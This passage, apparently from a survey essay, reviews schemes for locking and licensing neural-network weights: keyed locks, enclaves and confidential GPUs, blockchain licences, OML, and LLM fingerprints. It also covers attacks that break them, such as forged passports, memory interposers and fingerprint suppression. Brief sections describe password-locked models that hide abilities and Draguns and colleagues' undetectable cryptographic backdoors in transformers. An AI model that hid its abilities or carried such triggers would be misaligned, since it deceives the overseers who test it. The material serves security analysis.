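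*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* tested this on three locks: AdvParams, NNSplitter and CoreLocker. The experiment trained ResNet-152, a large image classifier, on MNIST, locked it, and then fine-tuned it on other image datasets. After fine-tuning, the three locked models reached between 76% and 93% accuracy without the key. On CIFAR-100, the AdvParams model scored 87.01% without the key and 87.35% with it. The paper's own lock kept accuracy without the key at the level of guessing.

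However, the comparison favours the new scheme because it simulates an owner's update, in which the new scheme puts everything learned into the removable 5%. A thief could retrain all the weights. The paper tests this separately, giving the attacker up to 20% of the relevant data. The attacker never got beyond 6.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, 26.6% on CIFAR-10 or 28.3% on Fashion-MNIST. These figures are suspiciously low, since 20% of Fashion-MNIST is 12,000 pictures, and a small network trained on those from scratch would normally get more than 80% right. The test is weak evidence of the lock's strength because the attacker would have done far better without the stolen model.

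The same paper cites an estimate that a supercomputer might need millions of years to crack a multi-layer network. Recovering the exact missing weights could take that long, but a thief could use different weights that work equally well.

The clearest evidence on language models comes from Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues, who in 2024 trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples often fully restored the hidden ability. It could also restore other abilities locked with the same password or with different ones. When the researchers had no good examples and could only score the model's answers, reinforcement learning (training by reward) still often restored the ability.

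A learned password therefore hides an ability without removing it. Someone who gets the weights and has a few examples of the desired behaviour can probably use the ability without the password. Such a lock may still stop people who can only prompt the model through a company's website, but the company could refuse to serve them anyway.

### Estimating what the lock changed

The factors in Song and colleagues' scheme are ordinary numbers, and a nearly correct factor works nearly as well as the exact one, whereas a cryptographic key is useless if a single bit is wrong. In the cat example, guessing 16 instead of 20 gives a signal of 3.2, and the answer is still "cat".

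Song and colleagues measured this tolerance on ResNet56, an image network with a main path and side branches. With the restoring layers in the side branches, the model kept at least 90% of its normal accuracy when all the factors were wrong by up to about 20%. On the main path, the factors could be only 4.8% too low or 3.2% too high. Even with this narrower tolerance, about twenty well-spaced guesses would cover the range from 10 to 50. When the whole model shared one factor, a systematic search found a good enough value in 53 tries.

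A search that kept adjusting its best guesses succeeded in all three trials with ten factors, using at most 2,000 tries each, although twenty possible values per factor give about ten trillion combinations. It worked because partly correct factors give partly correct answers, and it used only 100 labelled pictures to score the guesses. With 22 factors, one trial in three succeeded. With 44, none reached the target, although the recovered models averaged 52.6% accuracy. Average accuracy stayed below 10% with 88 or more factors.

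Using a separate factor for each of the 352 channels therefore looks much safer, though the search made only 2,000 tries, fewer than six per factor, and measured only how well each set of guesses performed. A thief with the file could also examine the weights. Multiplying a layer by 0.25 makes its weights smaller but leaves their proportions unchanged, so if the owner started from a public model, comparing the two might reveal the factor. Even without such a model, a thief could estimate it roughly, because trained networks tend to keep their signals within a typical range. Song and colleagues don't report testing either method, but they did try a tool that monitors the model while it runs, and it extracted 48.9% of the weights.

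Removing weights has a related weakness. A block of zeros shows the thief exactly which part of the model needs repair.

### Forging a second key

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes* that many passports work besides the owner's, and an attacker needs only one of them. They retrained the scale factors of a ResNet18 network on the full CIFAR-10 training data from many different starting points. Accuracy stayed close to the original 94.70%, although only about 60% of the new factors had the same sign as the owner's, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

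Forging a passport with little data is harder. Fan and colleagues had argued that passports could be trusted partly because scale factors rarely change sign in ordinary fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues got around this by adding a small auxiliary network that makes the factors easier to change. With less than 10% of the training data, they forged passports that brought accuracy to within two percentage points of the original. They tested three types of network on four image datasets, with up to 18 passport layers. The attack worked even with images that came from the same source as the owner's training data but did not overlap with it.

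With a forged passport, the thief can use the model and claim to own it. The real owner's passport also fits, so settling the dispute would require other evidence, such as a dated record of the original.

An attack of this kind seems quite likely to succeed against the newer split-factor scheme too, though Song and colleagues did not try one. The scheme's 352 hidden factors do much the same job as γ in a passport layer, since each multiplies one channel. Chen and colleagues trained such numbers directly, using calculations that show which way to change every factor at once. The search by Song and colleagues, which failed, did not use these calculations.

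### Cryptographic gates inside a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, can do exact calculations if someone sets its weights by hand. In 2024, Andis Draguns and colleagues used this to build cryptographic functions into a transformer. They wanted to warn of backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret phrase triggers and safety testers could not find, but the same construction could also serve as a lock.

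Such a gate stores a value y and opens only if the user enters a password p for which

h(p) = y,

where h is a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length code that nobody can feasibly reverse. Reading y from the weights doesn't reveal p. A password that is wrong by one letter gives a completely different code, so the attacker can't approach the right one step by step, as Song and colleagues did with their factors. With a learned password, by contrast, training decides how the network recognises it, and nothing guarantees that other inputs or small changes to the weights won't also release the ability.

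The gate protects the password but may not protect the ability it locks. If the weights that provide that ability are readable in the file, a thief can try to cut out the gate or force its output to "open", as with an access check in ordinary software. Fine-tuning might also bring the ability back without opening the gate. Draguns and colleagues reported that their backdoors withstood leading removal methods, but a thief's task may be easier than a safety tester's, because the thief knows which ability is missing while the tester doesn't know what behaviour to look for.

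To make the ability depend on the key, the owner would have to encrypt the weights behind the gate and use p to decrypt them. Decryption inside the network would add a lot of computation, and a licensed user could record the decrypted values.

Using cryptography doesn't by itself prevent unauthorized use of a model. *Keyed Chaotic Dynamics for Privacy-Preserving Neural Inference* (Fagan, 2025) uses a standard hash function to turn a key into a mask, a set of numbers that the user adds to the input and the receiver subtracts. The network that processes the unmasked input is an ordinary one, so a thief who has the network can run it without the mask. The paper is mainly about protecting users' data, and it describes its experiments as ongoing.

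### From image classifiers to large language models

Large models are easy to encrypt because encryption doesn't depend on what the weights represent, but Deep-Lock's method of decrypting every weight for each query is difficult to use at that scale. With eight billion weights, it would require decrypting 16 gigabytes for every token the model produces. An owner could avoid this by decrypting the weights once, but that would leave a readable copy in memory.

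Large language models are also easy to damage. Mengxia Yu and colleagues reported in 2024 that removing a single well-chosen weight can leave a model unable to write sensible text. But a thief could restore that weight after a modest search, so low accuracy without the key is even weaker evidence of a secure lock for language models than for image classifiers.

Tests on small classifiers can't show how well a lock resists repair. Lock designers typically give the attacker 10 or 20% of the training data, which is enough to train a fairly good classifier from scratch. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, 10% of which is 1.5 trillion. Few thieves could afford to train on that much text, but they probably wouldn't need to. A thousand examples of a thousand tokens each would be less than a ten-millionth of Llama 3's training data, and the password experiments suggest that small sets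 like this can be enough when the ability is still in the weights.

There is less evidence about locks that remove weights. The language models in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* have fewer than 200 million weights and only sort text into a few categories. A large model that has lost its most influential 5% of weights might need far more retraining than a password-locked one, but repairing it could still cost a small fraction of the original training bill. To decide whether to rely on such a lock, an owner would need to compare the cost of repair with the cost of training a new model from scratch, and the image experiments do not include that comparison.

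### A licensed user has a working copy

These designs are mostly meant to stop a thief who has the file but not the key, but a paying customer has both. In the example with the cat, the customer can multiply 0.2 by 20, store the result in the file and never need the key again. A customer of Deep-Lock can save the decrypted weights, and a customer who has received the missing 5% can restore it permanently. If the key is a pattern in the picture, a few lines of code can add it to every picture.

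Song and colleagues assume that customers follow the rules and don't share their keys. They give each customer a separate encrypted file, much like Best's permit codes of 1984, but every file decrypts to the same factors. For ResNet56 these are at most 352 eight-byte numbers, less than three kilobytes in total. If one customer publishes them, anyone with a copy of the model can unlock it. Song and colleagues leave revoking keys to future work, but revoking a customer's key would not make the published factors secret again.

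The only remedy is to stop customers from reading the key and the unlocked weights, which requires the special hardware that these designs were meant to avoid. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* relies on secure hardware to store and release its key, and does not cover attacks on that hardware.

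## Encrypted weights released only to verified hardware, 2018 to today

With a secure enclave, an owner can send a model to a customer's machine without letting the customer read the key or the unlocked weights. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

### How the custodian releases the key

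Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a typical design. (Pattern Labs is the security company now called Irregular.) The process has five steps:

1. The owner encrypts the weights with a key K and sends the file to the customer. K stays with the custodian.
2. The customer starts a small loading program in an enclave, which makes itself a fresh pair of keys, one public and one secret.
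3. The chip signs a report containing the enclave's public key and a hash of the loading program. If anyone alters the program, the hash changes.
4. The custodian checks the signature with a certificate from the chip maker, and compares the hash with a list of approved programs.
5. If everything matches, the custodian encrypts K with the enclave's public key and sends it. The enclave recovers K and decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

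The customer controls the network connection and can intercept the custodian's reply, but only the enclave has the secret key that decrypts it. The reply resembles Best's permit codes of 1984, which also delivered a shared key in a form that only one chip could read. The report is new, and it ties the key to a particular program as well as a particular chip.

The scheme is secure only if the chip's signing key, called the attestation key, stays secret. Anyone who extracts it can sign a report for an enclave that doesn't exist, and the custodian will send them K.

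The loading program contains no secrets, because the customer could find them by taking it apart. All parties can therefore inspect its source code. If the build process is reproducible, each can also compile the code and check that they get the same program. The custodian has to remove old versions with known flaws from the list of approved programs, because a customer could run one and use the flaw to extract the weights.

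The custodian's key server can run in the owner's cloud account, on a machine the owner controls, or inside the enclave itself. The cloud account is the most convenient, but an intruder with the owner's administrator password could rewrite the release rules and decrypt the weights. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline except when an enclave needs to load the weights.

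### Mithril's "AI DRM"

Mithril Security, a French company, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, built a small working example called AIGovTool. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes a custodian who leases a model to a borrower to run on their own premises, but doesn't trust the borrower with the weights. The makers call the enclave an "AI DRM", after digital rights management, the usual name for locks on films and music.

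The custodian ships a server with an Intel processor that supports SGX. The server's enclave starts without a model, contacts the custodian and proves which program it is running. The custodian then sends the model itself over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. The demonstration used COVIDNet, a small model that looks for signs of COVID-19 in chest X-rays.

The custodian also limits how many queries a user can make. Before answering each query, the enclave checks with the custodian's server that the user has queries left. A user who runs out can ask for more, and the custodian can refuse. To withdraw access completely, the custodian shuts down the server, and every later query fails.

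This design avoids the weakness of pay-TV cards, which subscribers could keep using by blocking the switch-off signal. A borrower who cuts the connection to the custodian loses access to the weights. However, a fault in the custodian's server also locks out every legitimate user.

The budget is an ordinary access check, since the readable weights are already in the enclave, next to the code that checks whether they may be used. On an unprotected machine, the borrower could delete that code. In the enclave, deleting it before the program starts would change the hash, so the custodian would not send the model, and the hardware prevents the borrower from changing the code afterwards. However, the off-switch cannot disable a copy of the weights that has left the enclave.

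### Enclaves that include the graphics processor

SGX protects programs on a computer's main processor, but large language models need graphics processors (GPUs). In an ordinary server, the weights travel between the two in readable form. *CloakLM* cites an attack called Hermes that reconstructed a neural network perfectly by recording this traffic.

Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU with a confidential mode, according to Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025). In this mode, the GPU accepts encrypted data, decrypts it internally and encrypts its results before they leave. It also disables debugging features that could reveal what it is doing, and signs its own attestation. The software that feeds the GPU runs on the main processor and handles readable weights, so the main processor needs an enclave too.

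Nvidia now promotes this combination as a way to sell proprietary models to businesses that want to keep their data on their own premises. In Nvidia's published design, the customer receives an encrypted model, and a key-release service unlocks it after checking the attestation. The model's provider never sees the prompts or answers. In 2025 Nvidia announced that customers would be able to run Google's Gemini models on Blackwell GPUs in their own data centres. It also lists Dell and SpaceXAI among the companies using its technology to protect model weights on customers' premises.

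The customer's privacy means the provider can no longer watch for distillation or other misuse. The provider could put a filter inside the enclave, but no one could review the conversations it flagged.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a system the company was developing to protect weights on the servers that run Claude. Most of the server software, which changes often, never has access to readable weights. A small loader decrypts them and passes them to the AI chip, and it accepts only programs with a signature showing that several engineers have reviewed the code. Anthropic was also considering a loader that would run the model on a request only after a safety classifier had signed the request. The lock would then also control what the model does, at least for requests the classifier can interpret.

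Anthropic called this early research. Not all AI chips supported a confidential mode, and sharing encrypted memory with them was still difficult, so the company would keep relying on its computing providers to guard the data centres.

### The cost in speed

Confidential computing is far faster than homomorphic encryption because the chips compute on unencrypted data. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, 2025) found that an H100 produces 4 to 8% fewer tokens per second with this protection. A company that needs 100 GPUs without it would therefore need roughly 104 to 109 with it.

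The loss shrank as Chrapek batched more requests and gave the model longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the newer H200. This makes sense if most of the extra work is encrypting data as it enters and leaves the GPU, because larger batches involve more computation per transfer.

Average slowdown figures can hide problems under heavy load. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly stable loss of throughput for both models it tested, but the larger one reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests than it could handle without protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that changes to software and configuration made protected models run almost as fast as unprotected ones. Speed is therefore no longer a good reason to leave weights unprotected on hardware that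 has a confidential mode.

### Keeping only part of the model in the enclave

Phones and many other devices have enclaves but no confidential GPU, and running a whole model in the enclave is slow. Some designers therefore put only a few layers there and leave the rest on the unprotected GPU, where a thief can read them. In 2024, Ziqi Zhang and colleagues showed that existing designs of this kind gave weak protection, because an attacker could replace the hidden layers with those of a similar public model and then train the result on a little data.

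Other designs keep the true weights off the GPU. The GPU does most of the computation with disguised weights, and the enclave corrects the results. Suppose two of a model's weights are (3, 4). The enclave multiplies them by a secret factor of 0.5, so the GPU holds (1.5, 2). For the inputs (2, 1), the GPU computes 1.5 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 5, and the enclave doubles this to get the correct result, 10.

However, like the split factors of Song and colleagues, this disguise leaves the weights' proportions unchanged, so a thief can compare them with those of a related public model. Real designs also shuffle the weights, but the thief can work out where each disguised group belongs by finding the group with similar proportions in the public model. *Game of Arrows*, a 2025 paper presented at the USENIX Security conference, used this weakness to recover the weights from every lightweight disguise it tested.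 It also proposed a stronger disguise that changes the proportions but requires more work from the enclave.

These attacks work best on fine-tuned versions of public models, which include many of the models businesses put on devices. If a developer trained a model from scratch and never released a related one, a thief has nothing to compare it with. Even then, the protection depends on obfuscation that someone may reverse, whereas an enclave that holds the whole model relies on the hardware.

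### Foreshadow

In August 2018, two teams of researchers announced an attack on SGX called Foreshadow. An attacker only had to be able to run software on the machine, and needed no special equipment or physical access. The attack exposed the contents of enclaves, including the attestation keys that Intel's processors used to sign their reports.

Until then, a leak from an enclave could seem to affect only that enclave. With a stolen attestation key, an attacker could convince remote custodians that an ordinary program was running inside SGX. Intel had designed the signatures not to reveal which processor made them. This protected users' privacy, but custodians couldn't tell a report signed with a stolen key from one made by an uncompromised machine.

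Foreshadow was a serious break, but Intel could repair the damage with an update to the processors' internal code and new attestation keys. Custodians could then refuse machines that hadn't installed the update. Cloud companies continued to expand their use of enclaves.

### Cheap attacks on server memory

Three attacks published in the autumn of 2025 have no such remedy. All of them use an interposer, a small circuit board that the attacker fits between a server's memory and the motherboard. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) point out in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the price of such a setup at about $170,000. They built theirs for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

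The Battering RAM attack gives an attacker access to protected memory under both SGX and SEV-SNP. It needs limited physical access to the motherboard and a device costing less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where much of the work took place. The same researchers had broken AMD's protection with $10 of equipment a year earlier, SecurityWeek reports, and Battering RAM gets past the defences introduced since. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracts an SGX attestation key. Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) puts the cost of the two devices at $50 to $1,000.

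Both attacks work on servers with DDR4 memory, an older type. TEE.fail extended the threat to DDR5, which current servers use. It also requires control of the operating system and takes about three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). These requirements are a small obstacle for someone who owns the server.

| Attack | Access needed | Equipment cost | Secret exposed |
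|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow (2018) | Running software on the machine | None | SGX enclave contents and attestation keys |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Limited physical access | About $50 | Protected memory under SGX and SEV-SNP |
| WireTap (2025) | Physical access | Up to $1,000 | SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Key behind SGX and TDX attestation; signing keys under SEV-SNP |

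TEE.fail is the most damaging of these for a lock on model weights. Chuang and colleagues extracted the secret from fully updated Intel machines and used it to sign reports for unprotected software. Without breaking Nvidia's chip, they also presented a confidential-computing attestation from an Nvidia GPU in another computer as their own, and ran a language-model application outside any enclave while still passing every check. A customer who did the same could ask the custodian for K, receive it in readable form and decrypt the model.

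The attacks exploit a choice that Intel and AMD made for speed and capacity. Their server processors encrypt memory so that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, which lets someone watching the memory recognise repetitions. Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, while the server version can protect up to a terabyte. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update can change the encryption in existing processors.

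### Physical attacks and the machine's owner

Intel and AMD replied that their products don't promise to prevent physical attacks. SC Media reported that neither company intended to issue a fix for TEE.fail. Both companies had already said in earlier documents that their server enclaves don't fully protect against someone with physical access. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* also excludes physical attacks and side channels.

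This exclusion is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a cloud company. The bank wants protection from other tenants, intruders and curious administrators, most of whom will never touch the hardware. The cloud company has guards and cameras, and would lose a lot of business if its staff soldered devices into customers' servers.

The makers of server enclaves assumed that somebody trustworthy would guard the machine. But when a model owner sends weights to a customer's building, the customer is both the adversary and the person responsible for the locks on the server room. They can open the case whenever they like, practise on a second machine and try again after a mistake. Anderson and Kuhn identified unsupervised access as the critical question in 1996, and Microsoft designed the Xbox One on the assumption that its owner would tamper with the memory.

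This makes Nvidia's claims for its on-premises design hard to reconcile with its threat model. Nvidia says the design protects the model from the infrastructure, the customer and whoever operates the machine, but the threat model excludes an attack that any of these parties could carry out. The claim holds against an operator who attacks only through software, provided the enclave has no exploitable flaws. Mithril's borrower is a harder case because the custodian distrusts them from the start. AIGovTool used a third-generation Intel Xeon, which takes DDR4, the type of memory that Battering RAM and WireTap exploit.

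Many customers will never try to steal the weights. A hospital that leases a model, for example, has a contract, a reputation to protect and no use for stolen weights. But a lock that relies on customers not trying offers little protection against a rival AI company or a government, for which $1,000 of equipment is trivial compared with a training bill of $78 million or more. RAND's two highest security levels, meant for models whose theft would be dangerous, require enclaves with protection against physical attack. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly concludes that hardware for enforcing rules on AI may have to withstand tampering by states.

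### New breaks and partial fixes in 2026

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret behind AMD's attestation using software alone, so keeping attackers physically away from a server is not always enough to protect it. Their attack, BadFuse, works on EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. The attacker needs full control of the server and the ability to replace its firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine. A server's operator has both, and can often replace the firmware remotely.

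AMD had designed its attestation to recover from break-ins. Each processor contains a secret root value, from which it derives a different secret for every firmware version by repeated hashing. In simplified form,

s₂₅₅ = root, and sᵥ₋₁ = hash(sᵥ),

where v is the version number. Nobody can run a hash backwards, so someone who breaks version 10 can compute the secrets for versions 9, 8 and so on, but not for version 11. After an update, a custodian can demand a report signed with the new version's key and be sure that the old break doesn't help.

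The root value works for every firmware version, including those AMD has yet to write. An attacker who has it can forge reports that the processor runs the latest firmware, so requiring updates no longer works. A custodian could refuse all processors of that generation, or only the affected one if they knew about the theft. Researchers had already extracted root secrets from AMD chips in 2021 by glitching, but they had to open the machine.

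Shen and Qin exploited a flaw that AMD had mentioned in a 2021 security bulletin without technical details. They reported it in January 2026, and AMD published a new notice in May. Part of the problem is in code that AMD can't change after manufacturing the chip. The result concerns only one generation of AMD processors, so it doesn't show that newer processors have the same weakness.

An attacker can also try to steal weights without reading the enclave's memory. *Kraken* (2026) studies how a GPU's electromagnetic emissions reveal the weights it is processing, and reports the first demonstration that a language model on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer card, leaks signals detectable at a distance. A thief might not need all the weights, because in a common kind of fine-tuning the owner changes only a small set of them and anyone can download the rest. However, detecting a signal is much easier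 than recovering a large model from it, and the demonstration doesn't show how much a data-centre GPU would leak.

Since new memory encryption requires new chips, the fixes of 2026 try to establish who has physical control of a machine. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that a trusted organisation, such as a cloud company, sign a certificate for the unique identifier of every processor in its guarded data centres. The custodian then checks that the identifier in the certificate matches the one in the attestation. An attacker who extracts the attestation key from a doctored server at home still can't pass that server off as the cloud company's, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to a processor the company hasn't certified. The extra check takes about five milliseconds. Intel offers a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD has one for cloud providers.

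Sakurai assumes that the attacker can't get into the organisation's buildings. This suits an owner who runs a model in someone else's well-guarded data centre, but it doesn't protect a model on the customer's premises, where the certificate would correctly identify the machine as the customer's. Until chips with stronger memory encryption arrive, an owner who distrusts a customer can keep the machine in a third party's building and let the customer use it remotely. The customer then has to send their data off-site, which many customers wanted to avoid.

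## Ownership tokens and blockchain licences, 2021 to today

An ownership token records who has the right to a model, while an enclave controls which machine can decrypt it. Some designers want to combine the two so that whoever buys the token also gets the decryption key.

A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, so no single computer can rewrite it. Ownership tokens, often called NFTs (non-fungible tokens), are entries in such a record, and they became popular in 2021. That June, Sotheby's auctioned one linked to a talking AI character made by Alethea AI. The character's answers came from GPT-3. OpenAI kept the model's weights, so the buyer gained no control over the model.

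### When Alice sells a model to Bob

Suppose Alice has a 16-gigabyte model and a token that names her as its owner. Bob pays her, and she signs a transfer that makes him the recorded owner. The model file hasn't moved. It is far too big to store on a typical blockchain, so the token contains only a link to the file and a hash of it. Bob can use the hash to check that he receives the right file, but the hash can't make Alice send the file or delete her own copy. She could keep running the model or sell another copy to Carol.

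An ownership token controls only the systems that check who holds it. A smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, can pay licence fees to the current holder. A key custodian can refuse to release a decryption key to anyone who can't sign as the holder. But the custodian makes that decision outside the blockchain, and the token can't stop someone who already has the key from using it.

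Some proposed standards for AI agents mainly organise records. Marlin (2024), in *ERC-7662*, suggests storing an agent's prompts outside the blockchain and keeping them private to the token's holder. Makeig (2026), in *ERC-8217*, links an agent's blockchain identity to the token or account that controls it. Neither proposal would stop someone with a copy of the underlying model from running it.

### Re-encrypting the file for the buyer

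In *ERC-7857*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) propose a token whose sale also delivers an AI agent's private data, such as its model and memory. In an earlier forum post with the same title, they complained that people who created agents on existing platforms had no blockchain record of their ownership. 0G, the company promoting the standard, adds that an ordinary token transfer moves only the ownership identifier and can leave the buyer with an agent that doesn't work.

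In the text published by Ethereum Improvement Proposals, a sale from Alice to Bob has four steps:

1. A program called the prover decrypts Alice's file and encrypts it again with a new key.
2. The prover encrypts the new key with Bob's public key, so that only Bob can read it.
3. Bob signs a message confirming that the new file is available in storage.
4. A smart contract checks the prover's evidence and Bob's signature, names Bob as the owner, and publishes his encrypted key.

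The contract can't re-encrypt the file itself, because everything it handles is public. If the prover runs in an enclave, the evidence is an attestation, which anyone with a stolen attestation key can forge. The alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret inputs. This needs no enclave, but Alice runs the prover and so learns the new key. The standard warns that Bob must re-encrypt the data at his next update, or Alice will be able to read the update too.

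With either method, Bob can be confident he is getting the file the token describes, but neither method deletes Alice's old copy. The standard also lets an owner clone an agent's data into a second token, so Bob should check the record for clones before he pays.

The sample code published with the standard has further gaps. It includes an ordinary transfer function that changes the owner without re-encrypting the file, which would leave Bob with a token for a file that only Alice can decrypt. After a sale, people whom Alice authorised to use the agent stay authorised until Bob removes them. An administrator can also replace the contract that checks the evidence. Developers could fix all of these gaps, but a buyer would have to read the code to check.

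The standard also lets an owner share the use of an agent without revealing its data. This requires a "Sealed Executor", which checks the user's signature and runs the agent privately. The standard calls this component crucial but leaves it out of scope, saying only that it could be a trusted party, an enclave or a system using fully homomorphic encryption.

The sale could work as Bob hopes if the agent had always run inside such an executor and nobody had ever held its data in readable form. The executor would look up the new owner and stop serving Alice. The lock would then be the executor, which could just as well look up the owner in a company's database. Using a blockchain instead would prevent any single company from altering the list of owners.

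### Open access with owner control

The OML proposal (open, monetizable and loyal AI) would require the owner's permission for every request to a model, whereas a token changes hands once per sale. It began in 2024 as the white paper of Sentient, a start-up that combines AI with blockchains, according to slides by Cheng. "Open" means anyone can download the model and run it on their own machine, though not necessarily read its weights. "Monetizable" means the owner can charge for each use. "Loyal" means the model enforces the owner's rules before it answers.

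Cheng and colleagues state the aim formally. Let M be the original model and L the locked one. For each request x the owner can issue a permission p, and d measures how far apart two answers are. An ideal lock has to meet three conditions:

- with a valid permission, d(L(x, p), M(x)) ≤ ε_utility
- with an invalid one, d(L(x, p), M(x)) > ε_robust, where ε_robust is larger than ε_utility
- L takes at most 1 + ε_overhead times as long to run as M.

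In plain terms, paying users get nearly the original answers at nearly the original speed, and everyone else gets noticeably worse ones.

The user's machine does most of the computation by running the network, while the owner keeps a small "critical compute" that issues the permissions. The slides suggest that if this part is small enough, a smart contract or a group of parties could run it, so that no single owner could arbitrarily cut off a user. A smart contract could not do this alone, because issuing permissions requires a secret key and a contract's data is public. It could, however, record payments while several parties held shares of the key.

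The security definition has two games. In both, the attacker has the complete locked file and can buy permissions for N requests. In the extraction game, the attacker must build a separate model that needs no permission and answers a new, randomly chosen request about as well as M. In the forgery game, the attacker must forge a permission that makes L answer a new request properly. The lock is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a small chance of winning either game. This standard is demanding because an attacker can win the extraction game by distillation as well as by cutting out the permission check.

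Cheng and colleagues prove that no lock can withstand an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited permissions, who could simply learn the model from its answers. They also estimate how many answers are enough to learn it with an average error of at most ε:

N ≥ C × (D + log(1/δ)) / ε².

D measures how complex the possible models are, δ is the chance that the learning fails, and C is an unspecified constant. Halving the error takes four times as many answers. An owner could therefore limit the number of permissions, but because C is unknown, the formula can't be used to calculate that limit for a real language model. A limit low enough to stop distillation might also be too low for a large customer.

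They also claim that indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) would make a secure lock possible, but the crucial step of their proof is weak. They argue that anyone who could remove the check from one obfuscated version could also remove it from an equivalent version in which the check is inseparable from the model. This is a contradiction only if such an inseparable version exists, which is what they needed to prove.

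### Catching unlicensed use after the fact

Cheng and colleagues' OML 1.0 gives up loyalty, so the model's weights work without permission. It does so because enclaves need special hardware, fully homomorphic encryption is too slow and skilled attackers can undo ordinary obfuscation. A company that wants to host the model signs a licence, puts down a deposit and receives the weights. With no lock on the model, enforcement depends on catching hosts who break the licence.

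The host promises to get a signed permission from a platform for every customer request, so that the owner can charge for it. To check this, the owner trains the model to give unusual answers to secret questions, called fingerprints. Inspectors pose as customers and ask these questions. If the host's service gives the secret answer and the platform has no record of permission for that request, the host has used the model without reporting it and loses its deposit.

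A host that reports a fraction *a* of its requests has probability *aⁿ* of passing *n* independent checks undetected. With 1,024 working fingerprints, a host that hides 1.4% of its requests has less than a one-in-a-million chance of escaping detection. With only ten checks, a host that hides 3.5% of its requests escapes detection about 70% of the time.

Whether that is enough depends on the deposit. Suppose it is 100 and the chance of detection is 30%. The host's expected loss is

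0.3 × 100 = 30.

A host that gains 20 by cheating ends up 10 worse off on average, but one that gains 40 ends up 10 better off. To deter cheating that gains 40, the owner would need a deposit of more than 133 or a detection chance above 40%.

This calculation assumes that a host who is caught keeps the gain. If the host also had to give it up, cheating for 40 would on average bring in 0.7 × 40 = 28 and cost 30, so the original deposit would be just enough to deter cheating. The calculation also assumes that the host cares only about money and has signed a licence, so it doesn't apply to a thief who steals the weights and has no deposit to lose.

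The slides list other weaknesses. Inspectors never check a host who uses the model privately, and the owner can't take back weights once the host has them. Penalties come too late if a single answer does serious harm. In the detailed version of the protocol, customers also lose some privacy because the host sends each request to the platform.

### How many fingerprints a model can carry

Owners need many fingerprints because a host who learns that a question was a test can block it from then on. But training a model to give strange answers to ordinary questions can damage its other abilities. Using meaningless strings of characters as the questions does less damage, though a host can easily spot them.

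Cheng and colleagues put 1,024 fingerprints into Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion weights, with little loss of accuracy. After ordinary fine-tuning, 712 of them still worked. When they started with 8,192, only 1,171 survived. The instructions that hosts add to customers' questions can also stop fingerprints from working. In one version of the model, they left only 47% working, but training the fingerprints with similar instructions raised this to 98%.

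In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) fitted 24,576 fingerprints into Llama-3.1-8B without a significant loss of ability. They use natural questions and choose sensible but uncommon answers, which need only a small change to the model. For each question, they rank the possible next words and set aside the most likely ones, which together account for 80% of the total probability. They then pick one of the next three at random. For a question about a breakfast drink, the answer might be "cocoa" instead of "coffee".

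The owner must also avoid accusing innocent hosts. Since the owner secretly picks one of three words, an unrelated model has at most a one-in-three chance of giving the right word. Its chance of matching all ten is at most (1/3)¹⁰, or about one in 59,000.

Several hosts could compare their copies of the model and refuse to answer any question on which the copies disagree. They could hide all the fingerprints this way if every copy had different ones. Cheng and colleagues therefore put each fingerprint in several copies. To catch two colluding hosts, for example, the owner divides the copies into groups A, B and C, and gives one fingerprint to A and B, one to A and C, and one to B and C. Whichever groups the two hosts belong to, their copies have at least one fingerprint in common. By repeating this with different groupings, the owner identifies the hosts.

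The number of fingerprints needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of copies. But the method works only if the colluders follow a simple rule, such as answering when all or most of their copies agree. If colluders can respond however they like, the best scheme in the paper needs fingerprints for every possible group of colluders. With 1,000 copies and three colluders, there are more than 166 million such groups, which would require far more fingerprints than any model could carry.

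### Suppressing the fingerprints

Ordinary fine-tuning is a mild test of a fingerprint, because the host isn't trying to remove it. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested ten fingerprinting methods against a host who knows the method but not the secret questions. Every fingerprint check failed for eight of the methods, and 94% and 65% of checks failed for the other two. The models remained useful to ordinary customers. Four of the paper's five authors had also worked on OML, so the criticism did not come from competitors.

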